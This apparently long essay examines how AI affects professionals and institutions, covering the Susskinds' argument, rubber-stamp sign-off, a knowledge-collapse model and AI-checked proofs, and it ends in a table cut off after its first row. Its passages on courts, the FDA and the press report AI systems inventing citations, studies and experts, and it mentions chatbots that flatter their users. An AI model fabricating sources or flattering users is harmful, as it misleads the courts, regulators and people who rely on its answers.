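In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard and Daniel Susskind argue that clients want results, such as good health or a settled legal dispute, and value professionals only as a way to get them. They describe professional privileges as a bargain in which society grants a monopoly in return for reliable, affordable help. They argue that the professions have failed to keep their side, because most people can't afford first-rate advice. In their view, once machines, or less expert people using them, can give clients the same results for less money, clients will go elsewhere and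 the monopoly will lose its justification.

LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, shows how much demand exists for such services and how hard the rules can make it to meet that demand. Since 2011 it has faced cases over unauthorised practice of law in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey. It compensated the Missouri plaintiffs and changed its business model, but was still operating when the New Jersey case began in 2024.

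Clients often can't tell whether they have got the result, which is a problem for the Susskinds' argument. Curl and colleagues point out that the quality of legal advice is hard to judge even afterwards, so clients rely on signs such as the lawyer's law school. A licence is another such sign. The Susskinds' argument is strongest where the result is plain, as when a city cancels a parking fine. It is much weaker for a will, which may go untested until the person who made it has died. In a lawsuit, the result also depends on doing better than the other side, so if both sides use the same AI, the one that adds a good lawyer may still win.

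Clients can also get advice elsewhere more easily than they can get permission. A patient may trust a chatbot's diagnosis completely and still need a prescription for antibiotics. Joseph Avery and co-authors would let non-lawyers and AI systems offer any legal service except representing clients in court, a proposal Curl and colleagues describe as one of the more ambitious. Professions will probably lose control over advice well before they lose control over acts that need a licensed person's signature.

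### Signing without deciding

Experts can keep signing documents after they have stopped making the decisions in them. American merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. At two minutes a page, a lawyer needs almost three hours to read an 88-page agreement. If AI drafts ten a day and the firm expects one lawyer to approve them all in eight hours, the lawyer has about 33 seconds for each page.

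Curl and colleagues treat human reading speed as a limit on how much AI can speed up legal work, unless people give up their involvement. They argue for keeping people involved, but describe this as a value judgement rather than a finding. A firm under pressure can give up that involvement without changing any rule if its staff approve work without reading it, as most people already do with privacy policies.

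An expert with plenty of time may still be unable to object. Wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists reading mammograms, and experts whose skill has faded will presumably catch even fewer errors. Incentives can also discourage experts from objecting. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI has to defend that decision alone, while a doctor who followed it can say that most colleagues would have done the same.

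The person who signed still takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Freelancers may face a similar problem without having even formal authority. Rajpal asks who should be accountable when a freelancer repairs a client's AI output and the client delivers the result as its own work.

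Rules that require a human can therefore keep professionals employed without keeping them in charge. A company may prefer this arrangement because it can blame the licensed professional who signed off. Unlike Narayanan's crane operator, who can see the load, that professional may approve AI work without examining it. A hospital could test whether its doctors examine the AI reports they approve by adding reports with known errors to their ordinary work and counting how many errors they catch.

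### Experts who train their replacements

Experts who do check AI's work carefully may be giving away the knowledge that makes them scarce. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) describes how doctors label scans to train AI, lawyers correct its drafts, and both may explain why they overruled it. This records judgements they might never have put into words, and a company can use the record to train the next version. The customer support tool that learned from top performers' conversations worked much like this. theahura suggests that AI companies could acquire almost any remaining skill by paying enough people to let them record it.

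An expert acting alone has little leverage over an AI system that many others also correct. If 10,000 lawyers correct a system equally often and one stops, the system loses a ten-thousandth of its corrections, while that lawyer loses the system's help. Each lawyer's corrections are worth little, but together they may be worth a great deal, so experts would have to bargain as a group for a share of that value, perhaps through a professional body.

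Even if all experts refused to help train AI, their refusal would achieve little in fields where a machine can check its own work. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess from little more than the rules.

In most professions, experts' judgement is harder to transfer to AI. An expert's correction shows what they changed but may not record the reason, which might have come from a phone call. Narayanan and Kapoor note that privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share sensitive data also limit what AI companies can learn from. Because laws and treatments change, experts have to keep supplying new judgements, though this may take far fewer of them than the profession has now.

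Ganuthula and Balaraman expect bodily skills to be the hardest to transfer, which is plausible for surgery. But they also count negotiation and courtroom advocacy as bodily skills. That seems mistaken, because negotiators and advocates work mainly by talking and writing, and both are easy to record.

### Whether the public still listens

Experts also need people to follow their advice, and there is little good evidence on whether AI makes them more or less likely to do so. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* (2026) reports a poll of 15,428 adults by the AI company Use.AI, in which 64% felt more confident challenging professional advice after checking it with AI and 46% said that credentials carry less weight than they used to. Among people aged 18 to 34, 70% felt more comfortable asking questions that challenge a professional after consulting a chatbot, compared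 with 49% of those over 45.

Use.AI has a commercial interest in these results, which also look inconsistent. Only 53% said they use AI to check what experts tell them before deciding whether to agree. If both figures cover everyone in the poll, more people said checking gave them confidence than said they check, so some were probably imagining what they would do. The poll also measures how people feel rather than what they do, and a patient who asks more questions may still take the tablets. Some patients will trust their doctor more after finding that the AI agrees.

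Ihor Herasymov, a co-founder of Use.AI, said that "AI has democratized confidence faster than it has democratised knowledge". The trial in which members of the public assessed medical scenarios gives this some support, since those who used a language model did much worse than the model alone. A patient who didn't tell the AI about an important symptom may therefore arrive more confident than its answer justifies.

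A better study would give AI to a randomly chosen group of patients before their appointments, then compare how often they and other patients followed the doctor's recommendation. It would also have to establish who was right, because a patient who rejects a doctor's mistaken advice is better off.

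## Can good AI advice reduce what a society knows?

Doctors who work out a difficult case sometimes learn something that other doctors can use. If AI gives them a good answer first, they and their patients benefit, but other doctors may never learn the lesson. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this loss can eventually outweigh the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical", and in their model knowledge collapses only under certain conditions. Popular summaries soon overstated the result by presenting the paper as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

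### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

The model divides the knowledge people need for a decision into general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and knowledge of one person's situation. An investor needs to know how shares and bonds behave, but also how soon they will need the money and how much they can afford to lose. A doctor needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with the patient.

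People who work on a problem of their own usually learn something more general too. An investor who reads up on pensions also learns about markets, and a doctor who puzzles over an odd case may notice something new about the disease. But they make the effort mainly to solve their own problem. What other people learn from it is a by-product, and each person's contribution is too small to affect how hard they try.

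The equations below use slightly simplified notation. They measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the likely error. *P*(*z*) is the chance that an estimate with precision *z* is close enough to the truth to be useful, which is 68% when *z* is 1 and 95% when *z* is 4. A doctor's knowledge of the patient has precision

*Y* = *b* + *m* × *e* + *τ*

where *b* is what the doctor knows without trying, *e* is effort, *m* is how much each unit of effort reveals, and *τ* is the precision of the AI's advice. The doctor's payoff is

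payoff = *w* × *P*(*X*) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y*) − *e*^*α*/*α*

*X* is the precision of general knowledge. *w* is the value of general knowledge alone, and 1 − *w* is the extra value of also being right about the patient, which is worth nothing if the general knowledge is wrong. The last term is the cost of effort, and *α*, which is above 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. Doctors work up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

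(1 − *w*) × *m* × *P*(*X*) × *p*(*Y*) = *e*^(*α* − 1)

Here *p*(*Y*) is how much a little extra precision raises *P*(*Y*). Better general knowledge makes effort more rewarding, so doctors try harder. Better AI advice raises *Y* to a level where extra precision matters less, so they try less. General knowledge in the next round is then

next *X* = 1 / [1/(*X* + *c* × *N* × *e*) + *d*]

where *N* is the number of doctors who pool what they learn, *c* is how much each unit of their effort adds, and *d* is how much the world changes between rounds, as new diseases and treatments appear. AI's precision *τ* is not in this last equation, so AI affects general knowledge only by changing how hard people work.

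### A doctor's patients over ten rounds

Acemoglu and colleagues did not fit the model to data, so the numbers in this example are invented but follow its equations. In each round, a new group of doctors inherits the general knowledge that the last group left. Before AI, general knowledge is right 93% of the time and doctors are right about the patient 88% of the time. Treatment succeeds when both are right, which happens 82% of the time.

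Then doctors get an AI whose advice is right about the patient 94% of the time without any effort from them, and they cut their effort by about 98%. In the first round, treatment succeeds 88% of the time, a good result for doctors and patients. But the doctors have added almost nothing to general knowledge while diseases and treatments kept changing, so the next group starts with general knowledge that is right only 84% of the time. Success falls to 79%, then to 72%, and by the tenth round to 51%. The AI is still as accurate about each patient, but doctors are combining its advice with an outdated understanding of the disease.

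The table compares AI systems of different accuracy, with *w* = 0, *b* = 0.5, *m* = 10, *α* = 1.2, *c* × *N* = 100 and *d* = 0.25. The last column subtracts the cost of effort from the success rate.

| AI's advice alone is right about the patient | Long-run effort (no AI = 100) | General knowledge right, long run | Treatment succeeds, first round | Treatment succeeds, long run | Long-run payoff |
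|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 93% | 82% | 82% | 71 |
| 78% | 55 | 92% | 83% | 82% | 76 |
| 84% | 35 | 91% | 84% | 81% | 78 |
| 89% | 17 | 87% | 85% | 79% | 78 |
| 92% | 4 | 76% | 86% | 70% | 69 |
| 94% | 0 | 0% | 88% | 0% | 0 |

In this example AI never raises the success rate in the long run. As AI becomes more accurate, the payoff rises at first, but only because doctors save effort. The payoff peaks when AI is right between 84% and 89% of the time, then falls. Further gains in accuracy help less because the advice is already mostly right, while further losses of general knowledge hurt more because less of it is left. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the payoff has a single peak as long as people initially know at least a little about their own situation. With some settings the peak is at zero, so any AI advice does harm in the long run.

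### The two conditions for collapse

General knowledge disappears completely at a finite level of the AI's accuracy only if a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts people's effort by more than 4%.

The figure of 4% comes from the case where general knowledge is already very poor. Suppose its precision falls to a quarter. The effort needed to maintain it then falls to a sixteenth, and the chance that it is right and the reward for effort both fall by half. If 1% less reward means 5% less effort, as in the example, halving the reward cuts effort to about a thirty-second. This is less than the sixteenth needed, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If 1% less reward means 3% less effort, effort falls only to an eighth, which is more than needed, and knowledge recovers.

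The other condition is that AI's accuracy passes a threshold, about 93% in the example. Just below the threshold, general knowledge settles at a level where it is right about half the time, but just above it, general knowledge declines until none is left. Even below the threshold, a society that starts with too little general knowledge can lose it all.

The most thorough reply to the model so far is Kallel and El Louadi (2026), which shares its main title, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, with Lovett's paper. It stresses that the model's conclusion depends on how strongly people's effort to learn responds to good AI advice, which nobody has measured and which probably varies a lot between fields. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and liability to think about, so they won't stop learning just because AI gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise accept that compulsory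 medical training sets a minimum level of effort.

However, Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they suggest that a weak response lets AI and shared knowledge coexist harmlessly. In the original model, a weak response prevents the sudden collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, and the long-run payoff still falls once the advice is accurate enough.

The 4% figure also assumes that people's contributions to general knowledge shrink in proportion to their effort, but someone short of time may well drop the public write-up first. If halving effort cuts contributions to a quarter, a response of just over 2% is enough to cause collapse.

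### Pooling what people learn

In this model, it always helps when more people share what they learn. The community learns more from the same effort, and better general knowledge gives everyone a reason to try harder. With ten times as many doctors in the example, general knowledge stays right 87% of the time even with an AI that would otherwise cause it to collapse. But the returns diminish quickly, and the tenfold increase raises the AI accuracy at which collapse begins only from about 93% to 95%.

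AI can help people pool knowledge, for instance by finding and summarising what others have written. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this protects general knowledge from very accurate advice only if pooling improves extremely fast. In the example, the effective size of the community would have to grow about twelvefold as AI's accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, and keep growing at that rate.

Kallel and El Louadi think the paper's most useful recommendation is to pool knowledge better, because universities, professional bodies and public archives can work on this without an international agreement. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, also wants public institutions that check and share knowledge, and argues that markets won't provide them because private predictions are more profitable.

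### A halt, then a cap

The paper's more controversial proposal is to make AI advice less accurate by adding random errors to it. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, regulators would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. They would then allow AI advice again, with its accuracy permanently capped at the level that brings the greatest long-run benefit.

If the doctors in the example lose their AI in the tenth round, their success rate drops from 51% to 44% while they relearn how to work without it. The next group inherits general knowledge that is right 92% of the time. Recovery is this fast because people in the model never lose the ability to learn, however long they have relied on AI. A real profession would need teachers to recover, and they might have retired.

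The case for a halt also depends on judging policies by average welfare over an infinite future, as Acemoglu and colleagues do. This is an odd measure, because the worse treatment patients get during the halt doesn't affect the average, however many rounds the halt lasts. A government would have to explain to those patients why it was withholding better advice.

Developers have no reason to make their products worse, and Kallel and El Louadi doubt that countries could agree on a cap or check that others kept to it. Rules for a single profession seem more feasible to them. Adding random errors is also a crude way to keep people making an effort. The maths students who got hints instead of answers still had to think, without being misled. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), which summarises the model for policymakers, allows for other ways to reduce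 people's reliance on AI.

### Do older experts keep knowledge alive?

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one round and works only for their own benefit. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies include older people who have finished building their careers and put their effort into passing on what they know. Anthropologists have argued that grandmothers played this role in human evolution. AI advice doesn't weaken these older people's motive to teach, because they don't do it for the private reward that the advice replaces.

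Accounting for this objection changes the results a lot. If a tenth of the doctors in the example kept up their old effort regardless of AI, general knowledge would settle at 85% accuracy instead of disappearing. Treatment would succeed 80% of the time, close to the 82% before AI.

But today's older experts learned their profession before AI existed, and Robbins doesn't explain who will replace them. If firms stop training juniors, as in Ide's model, the supply of older experts will eventually shrink too. Experts who like to help also need people to ask them questions. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) identified users of Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website for programmers, for whom answers made up at least 80% of posts before ChatGPT's release. These users are about the closest thing the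 site has to Robbins's grandmothers, and they posted fewer answers in the year after the release.

### When AI adds to general knowledge

The basic model also leaves out AI that discovers things. Acemoglu and colleagues add this in an extension, as a fixed amount *s* of new general knowledge in every round:

next *X* = 1 / [1/(*X* + *c* × *N* × *e* + *s*) + *d*]

General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, though for any given *s*, more accurate personal advice still reduces general knowledge. But *s* will probably grow as AI improves, and general knowledge could then rise even if people stopped contributing. Kallel and El Louadi consider the assumption that AI adds nothing the weakest in the paper, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

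In the example, if AI contributed as much to general knowledge as doctors once did, treatment would keep succeeding 88% of the time indefinitely, with hardly any effort from doctors. If it contributed a tenth as much, the success rate would settle at 80%, the same as with Robbins's older doctors. The most alarming result therefore depends on AI giving excellent advice while adding almost nothing to general knowledge.

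Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that that combination doesn't describe mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues had already named proof checking as an area where AI can produce something really new. But their model represents general knowledge with a single number, so a theorem that mathematicians understand is treated the same as one that exists only as a very long file.

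Medicine is closer to the model's original assumptions. AI can propose a treatment, but finding out whether it works may take years of clinical trials. The model's prediction is most plausible in fields like this, where conditions keep changing and neither people nor machines can check a new claim quickly.

### What Stack Overflow shows

Nobody has observed a knowledge collapse. The best evidence for any part of the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, where each answer helps the person who asked and stays online for everyone else. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. Vincent and Pham report in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* that by late 2025 the number of new questions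 was down about 78% from a year earlier.

Easy questions have declined most. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI system grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python. Basic questions made up about a third of the total before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years after its release. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% over the five-year period. The easy questions disappeared mainly from topics the site already covered thoroughly, so the loss of much of what programmers stopped posting probably mattered little.

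Han and colleagues conclude that harder knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a shrinking total. If the share of hard questions grew 3.6-fold while the total fell by 78% or more, the site gets fewer hard questions than before.

People may also have moved their problem-solving elsewhere. Vincent and Pham argue that programmers' solutions now end up in AI companies' private conversation records, and that other people still benefit when the companies train new AI systems on those records. They call this arrangement precarious because a company can raise its prices or withdraw its system at any time, whereas anyone could copy Stack Overflow's archive. In the model's terms, this would be a new kind of pooling under private control.

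Kim and colleagues found that some of the effort has gone into different contributions. People who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers, but askers accepted a smaller share of them, and the answers looked more like ChatGPT's. Pooling helps in the model because each person adds something they found out for themselves, so a thousand answers from the same AI add much less.

AI has kept improving while Stack Overflow shrank, but this doesn't refute the original theory, whose equations never make AI's accuracy depend on general knowledge. In those equations, the advice stays good and people become less able to use it. Kallel and El Louadi, using their own simplified version, expect AI's advice to get worse eventually as the human knowledge behind it declines, and consider this the theory's most distinctive prediction. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare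 through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and a co-author (2026) do model AI that gets worse by training on its own output, and find that everyone can use it sensibly and still end up collectively worse off.

Testing the original theory requires measuring how much less people contribute as AI improves and whether their decisions later get worse. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI at different times, counting both the work they finish and the documentation and explanations they share. Such a study could measure the response over months or a few years, but collapse depends on the response over much longer periods, during which professions may change what they require their members to learn.

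## Could institutions stall if AI takes the place of expert judgement?

In the model of knowledge collapse, a profession forgets things because its members stop making an effort. An institution such as law or medicine can also go wrong if its members still know plenty but none of them use that knowledge to question how things are done.

Experts notice when an institution's rules or purpose no longer fit. The March of Dimes, an American charity, was founded to fight polio. After the polio vaccine succeeded, the charity's leaders had to choose a new purpose, and they turned to preventing birth defects and premature birth. Experts also give reasons for their decisions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000. The tax office explains that its AI system found the debt and that nobody knows exactly how. Even if the amount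 is right, the taxpayer has no reasoning to challenge, and other people can't tell whether the same thing could happen to them.

Sometimes an expert has to disagree with the system. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when an early-warning system reported American missiles. He correctly judged the report a false alarm and, against his orders, did not report an attack. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that an AI system could do this, because it has nothing to lose and its objection would not sway the people above it. Somebody also has to answer for decisions that turn out badly. People accept many judgements they dislike because they know who made them and where to complain.

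### The argument that AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue that AI as companies now design it damages institutions, even when people use it as intended. They think it erodes expertise whether its answers are right or wrong. When it is right, people practise less, employers value them less, and less know-how passes from one employee to the next. When it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake, or it spreads. They add that AI "can only look backwards" because it learns from existing data.

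They also argue that AI removes deliberation from decisions. When a health insurer's software rejects a bill, the patient learns that the treatment costs more but not why. The rule behind the rejection is hidden in the software, so staff no longer discuss it, make exceptions for unusual cases or notice when it has become unfair. The developers have in effect made a moral choice in advance, without knowing the patients it affects.

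Hartzog and Silbey's last premise is that AI isolates people. Someone who asks a chatbot doesn't ask a colleague, and a chatbot that flatters its users gives them no practice in handling disagreement. In their view, people who rarely deal with each other lose the shared purpose that makes them respect an institution's rules. They conclude that institutions will become "ossified and delegitimized", unable to change and no longer trusted, and they call current AI a "death sentence" for them.

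The evidence for these premises is uneven. Experiments show that AI can stop people learning, but it is much less certain that experienced people suffer lasting skill loss. The claim that AI only looks backwards is now less convincing, because AI systems have produced new mathematical results. It still has some force in courts and hospitals, where the facts keep changing and somebody has to collect new ones.

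The best-documented case of a short-circuited decision involves an older kind of AI than chatbots. Dutch officials relying on an automated system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud and left them with no real way to contest the accusations. The case closely resembles Hartzog and Silbey's imaginary tax bill. But there was still some accountability, because the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

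The claim that AI isolates people has the weakest support. Half the students in one survey said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. In a study of office workers who had received careless AI-generated work from a colleague, 42% trusted that colleague less afterwards, but they would presumably also think less of a colleague who sent them careless work done without AI.

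Hartzog and Silbey have no clear example of an institution going through the whole process, from losing expertise to being unable to change. They expect DOGE, the Trump administration's "Department of Government Efficiency", to become the textbook case. DOGE used AI to analyse federal data and to help review programmes and contracts. But its leaders wanted to shrink the government, so the case can't prove Hartzog and Silbey's point about what AI does to institutions whose leaders want to preserve them.

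### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. His main objection, according to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, is that they never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to compare it with courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work, but real ones are often slow, expensive or closed to people without money. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Even a flawed chatbot might make the courts work better if it got more people to respond when they are sued for debt.

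The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site where academics discuss each other's work. He notes that Perlman's school has embraced AI enthusiastically and that Perlman disclosed that Claude had been "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text". Neither fact makes the objection wrong, but the objection leaves open how the comparison would turn out. The answer may well differ between a debtor with no lawyer and a patient who already has a good doctor.

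Horwitz objects on different grounds, arguing that respect for roles and hierarchy was collapsing before AI arrived. In 2020, for example, New York Times reporters revolted against James Bennet, who ran the opinion pages, even though news and opinion are separate departments, and the publisher gave way to them. Horwitz suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that was already under way. If so, AI is not to blame for everything, but it is still a concern because weak institutions are easier to damage. Hartzog and Silbey themselves concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time".

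In a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss the case for replacing general-purpose AI with tools built for one particular institution. If that remedy can be safe, the harm comes from how people design and use AI, and "death sentence" is too strong. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who admires the paper, also wants a narrower claim. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says the paper's argument is about current generative AI, not every possible kind. But the Dutch scandal suggests that narrowing the claim this way would leave out some of the best evidence.

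### Invented cases in court

Courts are the best place to test whether institutions stall, because someone has been counting the cases in which AI made things up. In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches data analysis to law students, started a database of court decisions involving material made up by AI. It held 149 cases that June, 690 by mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

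Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate British count, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven and a half weeks of the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Some of the drop may come from delays in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves about 940 earlier cases, but the database held 690 in mid-December 2025, so roughly 250 older cases were probably added later. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models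 and doesn't consider invented material a major problem for the courts.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts only cases that led to a decision about invented content, so it misses any that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. In the cases that were caught, judges explained what was wrong, punished particular people and changed the rules, which is roughly what Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to prevent. Appeals courts now quote Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". One southern American state has amended its court rules to require people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its records.

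Fake citations, however, are about the easiest mistake to catch. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases in such a brief are real, so looking them up won't expose a bad concession. Hicks thinks catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. The falling count of fake citations could therefore make AI's legal work look better than it is.

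### Science, government and the press

Scientists rely on peer review to find faults in each other's work before others build on it. AI can now write both the papers and the reviews. The website Retraction Watch has listed about a hundred papers with obvious traces of a chatbot, such as the phrase "as an AI language model", but these are only the careless cases. One early estimate was that AI had written up to 17% of recent reviews for some computer science conferences, though some of those reviewers may have written their own criticism and used AI to polish the English.

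The volume of AI-written work may become a bigger problem than carelessness. In June 2026 Perlman shared a law review article that Claude Fable 5 had written in less than an hour from a single prompt, according to TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026). An editor could easily need longer than that to judge whether the article's theory was any good.

Mathematicians already face this on a large scale. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes what readers have found so far. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error. Another 290 results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could assume it does. Three retractions out of 722 is a low rate, but mathematicians can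 hardly have read most of these papers closely within a month.

The evidence from government is more limited. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 press report in which employees of the FDA, which approves medicines in the United States, said the agency's AI assistant, Elsa, had made up studies. The complaint is worrying because the FDA relies on studies to make decisions, but it doesn't establish how often this happened or whether an invented study ever affected a decision.

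In June 2026, Techdirt reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five invented experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. The site has no connection with the newspaper USA Today, which quotes the group's real staff accurately. The case shows how easily someone can imitate journalism, but it provides little evidence about whether established newsrooms are getting worse. Readers who can't tell imitations from real newsrooms may still trust both less.

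### When buyers can't judge the work

A 2025 work of science fiction depicts an extreme case of such failures. A corporation buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of the architects and offers customers a chatbot. Behind it, underpaid workers and one overworked architect fix what they can. A property developer uses the chatbot to design a block of flats and loves the pictures. The finished building has no boiler room, and its basement is in the wrong place for the pipes. It overheats in summer and grows black mould. The developer pays for some of the repairs but still makes a bigger profit than usual because the design was so cheap. The tenants bear most of the burden and have little choice because of a housing shortage.

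Suppose an architect charges $200,000. An AI design costs the developer $20,000 plus $100,000 in repairs, while the tenants pay an extra $500,000 over the years for cooling and mould. The developer saves $80,000 and so would use AI again, even though developer and tenants together are $420,000 worse off. If tenants could see the defects in advance and live elsewhere, they would offer less rent, and the architect would be worth the fee to the developer.

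In the story, the same thing then happens in one profession after another. Companies dismiss experts who object as only wanting to protect their jobs. Mistakes multiply while the number of specialists who can repair them shrinks. The story ends in nuclear war, when an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and nobody like Petrov is there to doubt it.

The author calls this scenario very unlikely. Technology companies would have to be powerful enough to ignore a public that already dislikes AI, and a backlash would probably bring regulation long before the scenario played out. The author still finds it more plausible than the usual stories of AI catastrophe, because it only requires AI to be good enough to fool people, not brilliant.

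The story depends partly on AI staying mediocre, and progress since 2025 has greatly weakened that assumption. The author noted then that forecasting bots had not beaten top human forecasters and that language models did badly on olympiad mathematics. Bots have since matched the professional forecasters, and AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A company that replaced its experts with AI today would get much better work on many tasks than the corporation in the story does.

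The other part requires only that people trust AI more than they should, which can happen even with excellent systems. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of cases wrong, and suspicious staff catch 95% of the mistakes. One case in 200 then goes wrong. A better system gets 2% wrong, but the staff have come to trust it and catch just half of the mistakes, so the share of cases that go wrong doubles to one in 100.

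People do misjudge AI in this way. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and hundreds of lawyers filed citations they evidently hadn't checked. Companies can add to the confusion by hiding the human work. Amazon presented some of its shops as fully automated, while workers in India reportedly reviewed about 70% of the purchases. Another retailer could have dismissed its own cashiers because of what it saw there.

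How far trust exceeds ability probably depends on how soon people discover mistakes and who bears the consequences. In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look for fake citations, and the lawyer who filed them gets the blame. By contrast, tenants may notice mould in a building only after the developer has sold it.

### AI that finds experts' mistakes

AI has also exposed errors that experts missed for decades. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, like a periodic table. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked version. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents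 produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

Most of the errors this exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

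The experts' conclusion therefore held, even though one of their important arguments failed. This supports Perlman's point about comparing AI with institutions as they are, because peer review is supposed to catch a faulty proof of a central theorem and had missed this one.

Economists had a similar surprise earlier in 2026, when Axiom's checking system flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann had stated but never proved. It was part of his 1976 proof that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions, can't agree to disagree. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a reprint of a Fortune story, describes how Scott Kominers of Harvard, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, called his colleagues. Their reaction was roughly that it made sense and that Aumann knew this. Hartzog and Silbey fear that AI will remove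 the moments when experts stop and challenge each other, but in this case experts had left the assumption unchallenged for decades until a machine check prompted them to discuss it.

Neither discovery made experts unnecessary. Axiom is preparing its list of errors in consultation with group theorists whose work the classification rests on. Anyone who wants to know exactly what the Lean proof establishes also has to understand the definitions behind it, and the crucial ones run to around 5,600 lines, according to Xena. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved with them. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the theorem's list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. A definition that was too broad could still pass this test, so it is worth having people who know the groups read the definitions.

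AI can also turn what experts know into something others can build on. In November Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as a single library that researchers and AI agents can use directly in new proofs. A few weeks earlier, in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven mathematicians (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) had written that a well-coordinated effort could enormously expand mathematical discovery, but that a badly done one would probably cause "lasting damage". The damage could come from badly chosen definitions, for example. Once thousands of proofs depend on a library, changing a definition can mean repairing all of them, so mathematicians could be stuck for a long time with choices that nobody discussed.

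## What would each outcome mean for society?

Lawyers have filed citations that AI invented, but AI agents have also exposed a faulty proof that mathematicians had accepted. Whether a society gains from leaving more decisions to AI depends on whether AI more often introduces errors or catches them in a given field. The possible outcomes therefore differ in whether AI alone makes as few serious mistakes as AI with an expert, and in whether experts still make the decisions.

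| | Expert-led work | Premature replacement | Protected experts | Machine-led work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI reliable without an expert? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
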